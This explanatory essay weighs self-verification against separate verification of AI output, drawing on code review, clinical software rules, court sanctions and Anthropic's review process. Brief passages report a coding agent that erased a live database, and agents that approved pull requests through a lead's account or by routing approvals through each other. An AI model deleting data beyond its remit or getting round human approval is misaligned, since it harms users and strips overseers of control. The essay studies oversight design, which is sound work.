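# Should the person who acts on an AI output also be the one who verifies it?

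## Who produces, who acts and who checks

Verifying an AI system's output means judging whether it is correct, such as whether a patch fixes the bug, a diagnosis fits the patient, or an answer is true. People disagree about whether the person who acts on the output should also verify it. Some think so, others would give the job to someone else, and others would decide case by case, based on how much harm a mistake could do and what kind of mistake is likely. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and software teams, which were debating second checks well before they had AI.

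In software, for example, a developer notices that an online shop charges some customers twice and asks a coding agent (an AI system that can edit files and run programs by itself) to fix it. The agent writes a patch and opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate working copy of the project) into another. Collaborators can comment on the changes line by line, and automated tests run against them, before the merge makes them part of the project.

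Before the merge, somebody should approve the patch. The developer can read it, find it sound and merge it. Or a colleague who had no part in the request can read and approve it, after which the developer merges. The code is the same either way. When the person who puts the patch to use has also judged it, the arrangement is self-verification; when someone else has judged it, it is separate verification. (Self-verification in this sense is always something a person does. A model checking its own work is another subject.)

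Farrag and Saber (2026) open *Where Accountability Lives* with a developer who reads an agent's change, approves it and merges it. The change later fails on the live system, and they ask who was responsible for catching the fault. GitHub, where much of this work happens, has two relevant rules. Its terms of service, as Farrag and Saber read them, oblige individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it, which puts the duty on the developer. But according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, in a repository that requires approvals, a developer's own approval of a pull request from GitHub's agent Copilot does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it. A developer can follow both rules by testing the patch and having a colleague approve it. Where a repository requires no approvals, the second rule does not apply and the developer may check alone.

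Sometimes nobody checks. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using a coding agent to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data, and wrote afterwards that letting the agent both make and carry out the changes had removed the safety checks that should have stopped the deletion. After an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon took a step towards separate verification by introducing safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Press reports linked the interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls.

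### Four roles

The double-charging example has four roles. The AI produces the patch, the developer asks for it, whoever merges it acts on it (the actor), and whoever judges it verifies it (the verifier). The asker and the actor are easy to confuse because in a small team they are often the same person. In a hospital, an administrator may have set the software to read every chest X-ray, so that the doctor who treats the patient never asked for the reading.

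In code, the colleague who approves a patch may also merge it. That colleague is then both actor and verifier, which is strictly a case of self-verification, even though they come to the patch fresh. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sort 29,585 pull requests from projects that use AI coding tools by who started the work and who approved it, and they treat the account that merged a pull request as its approver. The merging account identifies the actor, but that person is also the verifier only if they judged the code before merging it.

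Verifying a result is also different from being accountable for it. Chung and Hassan separate endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is in the project. A team can be accountable for code that nobody endorsed, for instance when repository rules merge it automatically. Farrag and Saber distinguish five things: who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences, and what record remains. Arguments about who should check easily turn into arguments about who should take the blame, but an organisation can give different answers to the two questions.

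The verifier can be an AI. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI reviewer can submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default and an administrator has to allow it. Even when an approval carries a person's name, that person may not have made the decision. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a startup where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and GitHub stored each one as an ordinary approval by the lead. Anyone reading the log later could see which account had approved, but not who had decided. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) sets out an unresolved dispute over whether the invoker, the developer who asked the agent for the change, is the patch's author or its first reviewer.

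Much of the evidence comes from four settings, and the roles fall differently in each.

| Setting | Produces | Asks | Acts | Verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Software that suggests a diagnosis or dose, or raises a warning | The treating clinician, or the hospital that installed the software | The treating clinician | The same clinician, or a second reader |
| Code review | A coding agent | The invoker | Whoever merges the pull request, often the invoker | The invoker, a colleague or an AI reviewer |
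| Rating outputs for training | The model in training | The company that trains it | Nobody, at the time of rating | A paid rater |
| Debate | Two AI systems that argue opposite answers | Whoever poses the question | Whoever relies on the verdict; in an experiment, usually nobody | The judge |

Rating outputs is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Usually, paid raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly with the second.

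A rater verifies an AI output without acting on it. If a rater marks a wrong answer about a drug dose as good, no patient gets that dose as a direct result, but the mistake enters the training signal and may affect what the model later tells other people. Similarly, the judge in a debate between AI systems need not have any use for the answer. Debate is a proposed way to oversee AI systems on questions the judge could not easily settle alone. Two systems argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge picks a winner.

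An ordinary end user is at the other extreme. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and then takes them, is both asker and actor. They are also the verifier by default, because nobody else will check the answer, but they may not check it either, in which case there is no verifier.

This limits what the table's last two rows can show. A study of raters or debate judges can measure how well people judge AI output that they will not use. It can't show whether people who will use the output would judge it better or worse, unless it includes them too.

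### Ways for a check to fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more loosely, as over-reliance on an automated system. To apply that definition, one must first decide how much reliance the system deserved. Accepting an output unread does no damage when the output is right, as it is most of the time with a very reliable system.

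When the output is wrong, the person using it can make one of two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes the dose the software proposed even though the chart shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a shadow on a scan because the software did not mark it.

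Skitka's laboratory task separates omission errors from commission errors. Students flew a simulated aircraft with instruments that were always right and an automated aid that, as they had been told, was not. In six of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt although the instruments showed that a response was needed. In another six, it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. A student who did nothing in the first six events made an omission error, and one who followed the wrong recommendation in the other six made a commission error. A second group did the task without the aid, to show how many of the unprompted events students would miss anyway. No such comparison is possible for commission errors, because students without the aid have no recommendation to follow.

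The same asymmetry turns up in code review. A reviewer can see a bad line in an agent's patch, but if the agent forgot to handle refunds, the reviewer has to think of refunds unprompted.

A related term is complacency, which occurs when an operator's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*). A reviewer with six pull requests waiting is in that position, whatever they think of the agent.

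The usual remedy is a second check, and medicine has the most careful terms for it. An independent check is made without seeing or relying on the earlier judgement, so that the first checker's errors don't influence the second's. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the example of a pharmacist who must recalculate a chemotherapy dose without knowing the first person's result. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* contrasts this with a primed check, in which two people work together or one suggests to the other what they will find. Much double checking on hospital wards is done by two people working together. Pfeiffer (2020) describes a procedure in which one nurse reads the prescription aloud while another compares it with the label, and then they swap, so each hears what the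 other expects.

A separate verifier is not necessarily an independent one. A colleague who sees the developer's comment "tested, looks good" on a pull request before reading the code has already been primed by the developer. With AI, the verifier also has two earlier judgements to be independent of, the machine's and the first person's. A radiologist can read the scan before looking at the software's marks, but a code reviewer cannot avoid the machine's output, because the patch under review is that output. An independent check of code can therefore only mean one made without seeing the developer's verdict or, if the team is strict, the agent's own explanation of what it did.

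The medical terms need one adjustment before they fit AI. *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, defines a self-check as a person's check of a task they completed themselves. ECRI argues for a second person because someone who prepared a medicine will tend to see what they expect when they check it. Someone who verifies an AI output before acting on it is checking a machine's work. They may still have expectations, since they wrote the request and may have steered the agent for an hour, but how far ECRI's concern applies to them still has to be established.

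Adding a person can also lead to social loafing, where people put in less effort because someone else is also responsible for the task. For example, a developer might skim an agent's patch because a colleague will review it, while the colleague skims it because they assume the developer tested it. This can happen even if neither of them trusts the agent. The problem comes from how people share responsibility, so it could also occur with code that a human wrote.

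### What the evidence has to answer

The choice between the arrangements depends on three questions, one of which is whether the second checker's errors are independent of the first's. Two checkers who miss different faults will let few through between them, but the second reading adds almost nothing if the same plausible comment in the code fools both.

Checkers also differ in how much time they have. A colleague may have ten minutes to review a patch that the developer has worked with all morning, and having two people read everything takes more of a team's time. A fair comparison would hold total time constant, with one person given forty minutes and two people given twenty each. If a study adds the second reader's time to the total instead, the result partly measures the effect of the extra time.

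A direct test of how many errors each arrangement catches would give the same outputs, with their faults already known, to people who will use them and to people who will not. It would count the faults each group found, separating omissions from commissions. It would also count the sound outputs each group wrongly rejected, since a verifier who rejects everything catches every error. Few studies come close to this. More often, researchers have measured only one arrangement, or compared one checker with two without asking whether either was the actor. Any conclusions drawn from such work about actors and separate verifiers are inferences.

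## The case for having the actor do the checking

The simplest arrangement is for the person who acts on an AI output to check it first. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the actor knows best what the output is for and has to answer for the result. They add that handing the check to someone else loses information and leaves nobody clearly responsible. Most would let a colleague check the output too, but they don't want the actor to rely solely on someone else's approval.

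### Knowing what the output is for

Suppose the agent stops the online shop's double charges by rejecting any second order for the same item within a minute. The code is tidy and passes the tests, but the developer who asked for the fix knows from reading complaints that some customers place two identical orders on purpose, to send gifts to two addresses. A colleague who reads only the patch has no reason to object.

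Doctors are often in the developer's position. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects clinicians to weigh a software recommendation alongside what else they know about the patient. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives a reason: no model covers every relevant factor, so even a good one will sometimes make misleading suggestions. A second reader who has only the record the software used may miss the same factors.

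Knowing the context helps a checker most when an output is sound in itself but wrong for its purpose, and much less when the fault is technical. A developer who knows the customers well may still miss that a patch stores their card numbers insecurely, while a security specialist who has never heard of the shop might spot it at once.

Developers can also write down some of the context. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends that every pull request include a sentence or two on its purpose, evidence that the code works, a description of the risk and the AI's part in the work, and pointers to one or two places that need human judgement. A colleague with those notes has some of the developer's advantage, but only for the things the developer thought to mention. Osmani is giving practical advice and did not measure whether developers or their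 colleagues catch more errors, so how much of the advantage remains is a guess.

### The US rule for clinical software

US law treats the actor's ability to check as a reason for lighter regulation. In 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support software from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

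"Independently" here means using one's own judgement. The clinician may well have already seen the recommendation, so the check is not independent in the stricter sense of being made without knowing the earlier verdict.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's current guidance on the rule, recommends that makers meet the last condition by saying which professionals and patients the software is for, listing its inputs, and explaining in plain language how the algorithm was built and tested. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one of FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease shows the doctor how the patient's details match the criteria in a treatment guideline and whether any expected information is missing from the record.

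The doctor also needs time to review the basis for the software's advice. FDA considers that software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have that time. It therefore leaves alone some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but regulates such software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials stressed that the four conditions had not changed. FDA does now interpret them differently. The 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation, but FDA now tolerates a single one if only one is clinically appropriate. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Cooley,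 calls FDA's treatment of automation bias controversial because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and FDA supports its concern with a single paper from 2004.

The rule gives only limited support to self-verification because it covers only what the software must make possible. A product can meet all four conditions even if the doctors who use it never look at the basis for its advice.

### Answering for the result

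GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) says that the person accountable for code a model helped write is "the developer who hits 'Merge.'" GitHub also says that it designed the merge button in 2008 to require approval from at least one other developer. So GitHub holds the actor responsible but still wants someone else to check the code.

Courts expect the responsible person to do the checking. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs full of invented case law. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had written drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI systems to look for errors, but he had not read the final versions before filing. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a filing should have "personally read and verified" every citation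 in it.

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings before AI. The California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling that compared checking AI output to checking a brief drafted by a law clerk or an intern. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), another California appeal panel held that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief", whether or not AI was involved. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, without expressly finding that AI had produced them.

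People who must answer for a result might check it more carefully, and psychologists have tested whether they do. When nothing is at stake, people check badly. In the simulated flights that Skitka reported to NASA, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they knew the aid could be wrong. On average they guessed that about 82% of its recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

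Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Different groups of students had to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, how well they tracked a moving target, or nothing at all. Automation bias fell only among the students who answered for overall performance or accuracy. If the same holds at work, making developers answer for how many patches they merge would not reduce their automation bias.

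Later support is mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who had been made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, possibly because it added little to the responsibility they already felt. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments.

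None of these experiments compared an actor with a separate verifier. The people held accountable were flying the aircraft or picking out the targets themselves, but an organisation could also hold a reviewer accountable for missed errors. The results therefore support holding whoever checks accountable for accuracy, but they don't show that the checker should be the actor.

The actor is also often not the one who suffers from a mistake. Someone who takes two medicines together because a chatbot said it was safe bears the full consequences. If a doctor follows bad advice, though, the patient is harmed, while the doctor faces blame, guilt or a lawsuit. These may be strong incentives to check, but professional rules and courts create some of them and could impose them on a second checker too.

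### What gets lost in a hand-off

Errors can go unchecked when one person hands AI output to another. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute before the federal court for the Central District of California (2025), two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at the other firm, who worked it into the text. They did not know AI had been involved and did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing the brief. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

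The recipients of the outline did not know the most important fact about it, which was that AI had written it. They might well have read it differently if they had. The special master, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle the dispute over documents, then told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the citations. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 in total but declined to punish any individual, calling the affair a "collective debacle".

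If the lawyer who used the AI had checked the outline, the errors would never have left the first firm. But a proper check by the second firm would also have caught them, and the person who eventually caught them was an outsider who hadn't helped write the brief. The case shows what can happen when several people could check and each leaves it to the others, but not how often that happens or whether one lawyer working alone would have been more careful. The lawyer in *Noland* had nobody to hand the work to and still didn't read his briefs.

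The argument is stronger in software, where somebody has to maintain the code once it is in use. Osmani asks how an engineer called out at two in the morning is supposed to fix code that its own author can't explain. A developer who has checked a patch properly knows how it works and can help when it breaks. If a colleague does the checking instead, the colleague gains that understanding but may have moved on to other work. A study that counted only the errors caught before the merge would miss this benefit.

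This argument depends on the developer reading the code, and many developers who work alone now read only the key parts and rely on automated tests for the rest. Osmani quotes one, Peter Steinberger, who says he doesn't read most of his code. Tests can show that the code works in the cases they cover, but the developer learns much less from them about how to repair it than from reading it.

### Blame without the means to check

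The main objection is that being responsible for an output does not make someone able to check it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room light showed only that a valve had been sent the command to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and much of the blame later fell on them.

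Health care providers are now making a similar complaint about AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Provider groups replied that the companies that make these tools should be responsible for their safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They have a point about the tools, since a company can test its software on thousands of past cases and measure how often it is wrong, which no single doctor can do. But the company will not be present when the software gives advice about a particular patient, and somebody still has to judge whether that advice fits.

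The harder the check is, the less fair it is to blame the actor for missing an error. The lawyers' check was easy, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, so it is reasonable to punish a lawyer who didn't bother. The students in the flight experiments also had an easy check, because their instruments were always right and were on the same screen as the aid. A doctor looking at a risk score calculated from hundreds of variables has nothing like that to compare it with, and in trials wrong AI advice has misled even experienced clinicians. The accountability experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether pressure helps when the person has no good way to find the error.

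Lack of time can make even an easy check unrealistic. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over citations invented by AI, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

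Supporters of self-verification can reply that all this is a reason to equip the actor better, not to give the checking to someone else. A doctor who can see which facts about the patient led to a recommendation can better question it, which is what FDA's guidance is meant to achieve. For developers, some of the help can come from AI. GitHub found in interviews that developers who ran its AI reviewer on their code before opening a pull request cut later back-and-forth with colleagues by about a third. But the gain came mostly from catching trivial problems, such as untidy imports and missing tests, so it is little evidence that AI review helps with the serious errors that the objection is about.

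More time would also help, but it costs money, and a separate verifier could use the same extra minutes. In an emergency there is no extra time. For urgent decisions, the FDA regulates the software as a device, so the doctor's own review is no longer the main safeguard.

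## The case for a separate verifier

A developer who has no time to read an agent's patch properly can ask a colleague to read it. Some people think a colleague should read it even when the developer has time, for three reasons. People examine their own conclusions less critically than other people's, a developer who wants the task finished has a reason to approve the patch, and a second person may miss different errors.

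### Going easy on one's own reasoning

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's by having them evaluate their own without knowing it. In the study, 237 people in the United States answered five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and explained their choices. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers. On four of the problems, the researchers had written the explanation. On the fifth, they presented the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the participant that they had originally picked a different answer.

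When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among those who hadn't, 56% had rejected their own argument. This group rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, produced nearly the same figures: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones. This time participants gave a quick, intuitive answer first and could change it while writing a justification. Only 23 of 164 did, and they were about as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one. Participants were better at spotting their bad answers when they read their own arguments a few minutes later, presented as a stranger's, than when they wrote them.

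One reason for caution is that some participants may have rejected the argument just to stand by what they took to be their own choice, since rejecting it meant keeping the answer that the researchers had falsely attributed to them. That can't be the whole explanation, because they would then have rejected good and bad arguments equally often. Another doubt, raised in the magazine Discover, is that the analysis left out everyone who noticed the trick. Those people tended to be the better reasoners, so perhaps the others weren't paying much attention. The extra scrutiny also led participants to reject about two in five of their own sound arguments, and a reviewer who did the same would send back a lot of good patches.

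Trouche and colleagues connect the effect to disagreement. People tend to be less critical of any argument whose conclusion they already accept, whoever wrote it, and the trick made participants think they disagreed with this one. If that is right, a colleague who expects the patch to be fine has little advantage over the developer, so the experiment supports using a sceptical reviewer more than it supports using any second person.

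### When a machine wrote it

The experiment is harder to apply to AI output because the developer who asked for a patch did not write it. They might read the agent's code as critically as they would a stranger's.

People can come to feel that something they only helped to make is theirs. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites evidence for an "I designed it myself" effect, in which helping to create something can make people value it more. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories that AI produced. The paper also describes earlier research in which people felt little ownership of a message that AI wrote entirely for them, yet did not regard the AI as its author.

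*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found that people also tend to feel little ownership of routine work they delegate to AI, such as emails and formatting. Respondents were sure they could have done 63% of low-ownership tasks without AI, compared with 42% of high-ownership tasks. One person quoted in the paper expected to be annoyed at having to patch the work later, because they didn't feel responsible for it.

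A developer who has steered an agent for an hour is therefore probably more like the author of an argument than a developer who typed a single line. The second developer may be less attached to the patch, but may also care too little to read it. This is a guess, because these findings are about how people feel about AI-assisted work and don't show whether a sense of ownership makes them miss errors.

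People may check work too leniently even when they didn't write it. A developer who wants the double charges to stop, and sees the tests pass, already believes that the patch works. If agreeing with a conclusion is what relaxes people's standards, that belief could be enough to make the developer check the patch less carefully.

### A reason to approve

The developer also has something to gain from believing it. Approving the patch closes the complaint, while rejecting it may mean another hour with the agent. A colleague who finds a fault doesn't have to spend that hour.

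Finance has long handled this kind of conflict through separation of duties, under which no one person controls every step of a sensitive process. The clerk who sets up a payment, for example, cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the principle to accounting and notes that it now appears in a standard catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The rule makes theft harder, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and it gives someone else a chance to catch honest mistakes. With an AI patch, the usual worry is an impatient developer, who may sincerely believe that they have checked the code well enough.

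The colleague also has a reason to approve the patch too easily, because doing so is the quickest way back to their own work. If the code fails at night, the developer rather than the colleague may have to get up and fix it. Using a separate verifier removes one reason to approve too easily, but it can also remove a reason to check carefully, unless the verifier has to answer for missed errors.

Software can also make it look as if two people were involved when only one was, or none. At the startup Manji describes, the technical lead's account gave 86 approvals while the approval rule was in force. Agents submitted all of them, often through a script that approved only if all the automated checks had passed. The approvals met the rule because they came from an account other than the author's.

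A second agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". A developer who has one agent write a patch and tells another to approve it still controls both steps.

### A mind that fails differently

Even an honest and patient developer will miss some faults. Suppose the developer and a colleague each miss one fault in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same faults, the colleague catches nothing new and one in five still gets through.

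Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) why this benefit may be smaller for AI-written code. Human programmers make slips, misapply rules and become overconfident, and a reviewer can often catch the resulting faults "by thinking differently". A language model builds code from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. A colleague may therefore miss the same faults as the developer.

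Spinellis also gives a reason not to rely on the developer alone. Programmers who write code themselves won't get far without first understanding the system. Someone who accepts an agent's patch can skip that step, and may believe they understand the change when they don't. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things like sewing machines or can openers work much better than they do. Asking a colleague to explain the patch might expose such a gap, but only if the colleague doesn't have the same illusion.

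The verifier could also be another AI. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when researchers presented the answer as its own, but not when they attributed it to another model. This finding is little evidence of whether two models would miss the same bugs.

### Two people for a face match

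Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a stadium's system flagged a visitor as banned, for example, one guard could not turn the visitor away based on the match alone.

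Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the part of the Act that explains the rule. Lawmakers wanted the extra check because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. But one of the two verifiers may be the person operating or using the system, such as the guard who will act on the match. The Act therefore combines self-verification with separate verification. The recital adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the two verifications can be enough. Neither text specifies whether the second person may see the first person's verdict, so it is unclear whether the check must be strictly independent.

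The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Yet a wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or affect an asylum claim, so the case for a second verifier based on possible harm is at least as strong there as at a stadium.

The rule does not apply until December 2, 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It will be some time before anyone can tell whether the second person catches wrong matches.

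### Senior approval at Amazon

Amazon reportedly planned a stricter form of separate verification for its programmers in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a more senior engineer would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Spinellis's argument suggests a possible reason, since he expects junior programmers to be more likely to overestimate their understanding and accept faulty AI code.

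Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, engineers had to get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems during a 90-day "code safety reset". That rule would be compatible with Amazon's denial if it covered both human-written and AI-assisted changes. Amazon's cloud division had already announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that it did not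 specify who counts as a "peer".

According to Amazon, in the incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer might have caught the mistake, but perhaps only if they knew about the advice, because the code change alone could have looked like a colleague's ordinary work.

### What critics say

Critics of separate verification say the second person lacks the actor's context. If they are right, separate verifiers should miss outputs that are unfit for purpose, like the patch that blocks deliberate repeat orders, more often than actors do, even when the actor has left notes for the verifier.

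A separate check also takes time, because the colleague has to learn what the developer already knows before judging the output. Critics expect the developer to catch more errors than the colleague would in the same amount of time. Only a comparison that holds total checking time constant can test this.

The most damaging objection to a separate verifier, if it is true, is that the first person checks less carefully because a colleague will check too, which is known as social loafing. The arrangement fails if the first person misses more additional errors than the second person catches, which can happen even if the first person still does some checking. Researchers have studied whether a second person helps in flight crews and among nurses.

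## The case for assigning checks by risk

Some teams first ask what could go wrong with a patch, then choose a check that would catch it, such as a review by a colleague or the developer, or an automated test. This may be a better starting point than asking whether the developer or a colleague should check the patch.

The agent's patch for the double charges could fail in several ways. If some customers still pay twice, a test that places an order and counts the charges will show it without anyone reading the code. If the patch stores card numbers insecurely, a security review is more likely to catch it than the developer is. If it blocks customers who place two identical orders on purpose, the developer is the person most likely to notice. If it breaks something nobody thought of, the shop may find out only by switching the patch on for a few customers and watching what happens. Having a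 second person read every patch would take more work than running a test to catch the double charges, and it would not reliably catch the problems nobody thought of.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that how quickly a team can stop reading its code line by line depends on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. A shop can remove a bad software patch in minutes, though refunding customers may take longer. A hospital can't take back a wrong dose, so the argument is harder to apply there. Some breast screening trials have nonetheless used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

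The growing volume of AI-written code makes it harder to check everything. According to Osmani, the typical engineer at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody reads that much carefully. Asking people to approve everything can also dull their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and over time stop looking closely at what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may have been fine.

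### How the Claude Code team checks a change

The Claude Code team uses Claude to write about 90% of the product's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team checks that code. Wang, Osmani and a third co-author consider "did a human read the code?" a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

The first checks come before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. This review is more independent than having the first agent reread its own work, but both agents are Claude and may share blind spots.

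Once the pull request is open, it has to pass more automated checks. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of its commercial AI review at $15 to $25 per pull request.

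An AI classifier then sorts each change by risk, which determines whether nobody, one person or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's result. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists examples including billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

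Before the merge, the automated checks run again on the latest version of the code. The team then releases the change behind a flag, a switch that can turn new code off without another release. Anthropic's employees use the change first, and customers get it gradually. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can turn the feature off, fix the code or undo the merge.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It is therefore aiming for self-verification at most on most changes, and it saves separate verification for riskier ones. In the commercial version, a customer can similarly require two people for billing code and one for test data, and the author can be one of them, according to Anthropic's product guide, *Claude Approvals*. A two-person rule may therefore mean the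 developer and one colleague, as the EU's rule on face matches also allows.

### More merges, fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team went from 1,000 changes a month with 50 reverts to 2,000 with 60, the share would fall 40%, from 5% to 3%, but the team would have ten more reverts each month.

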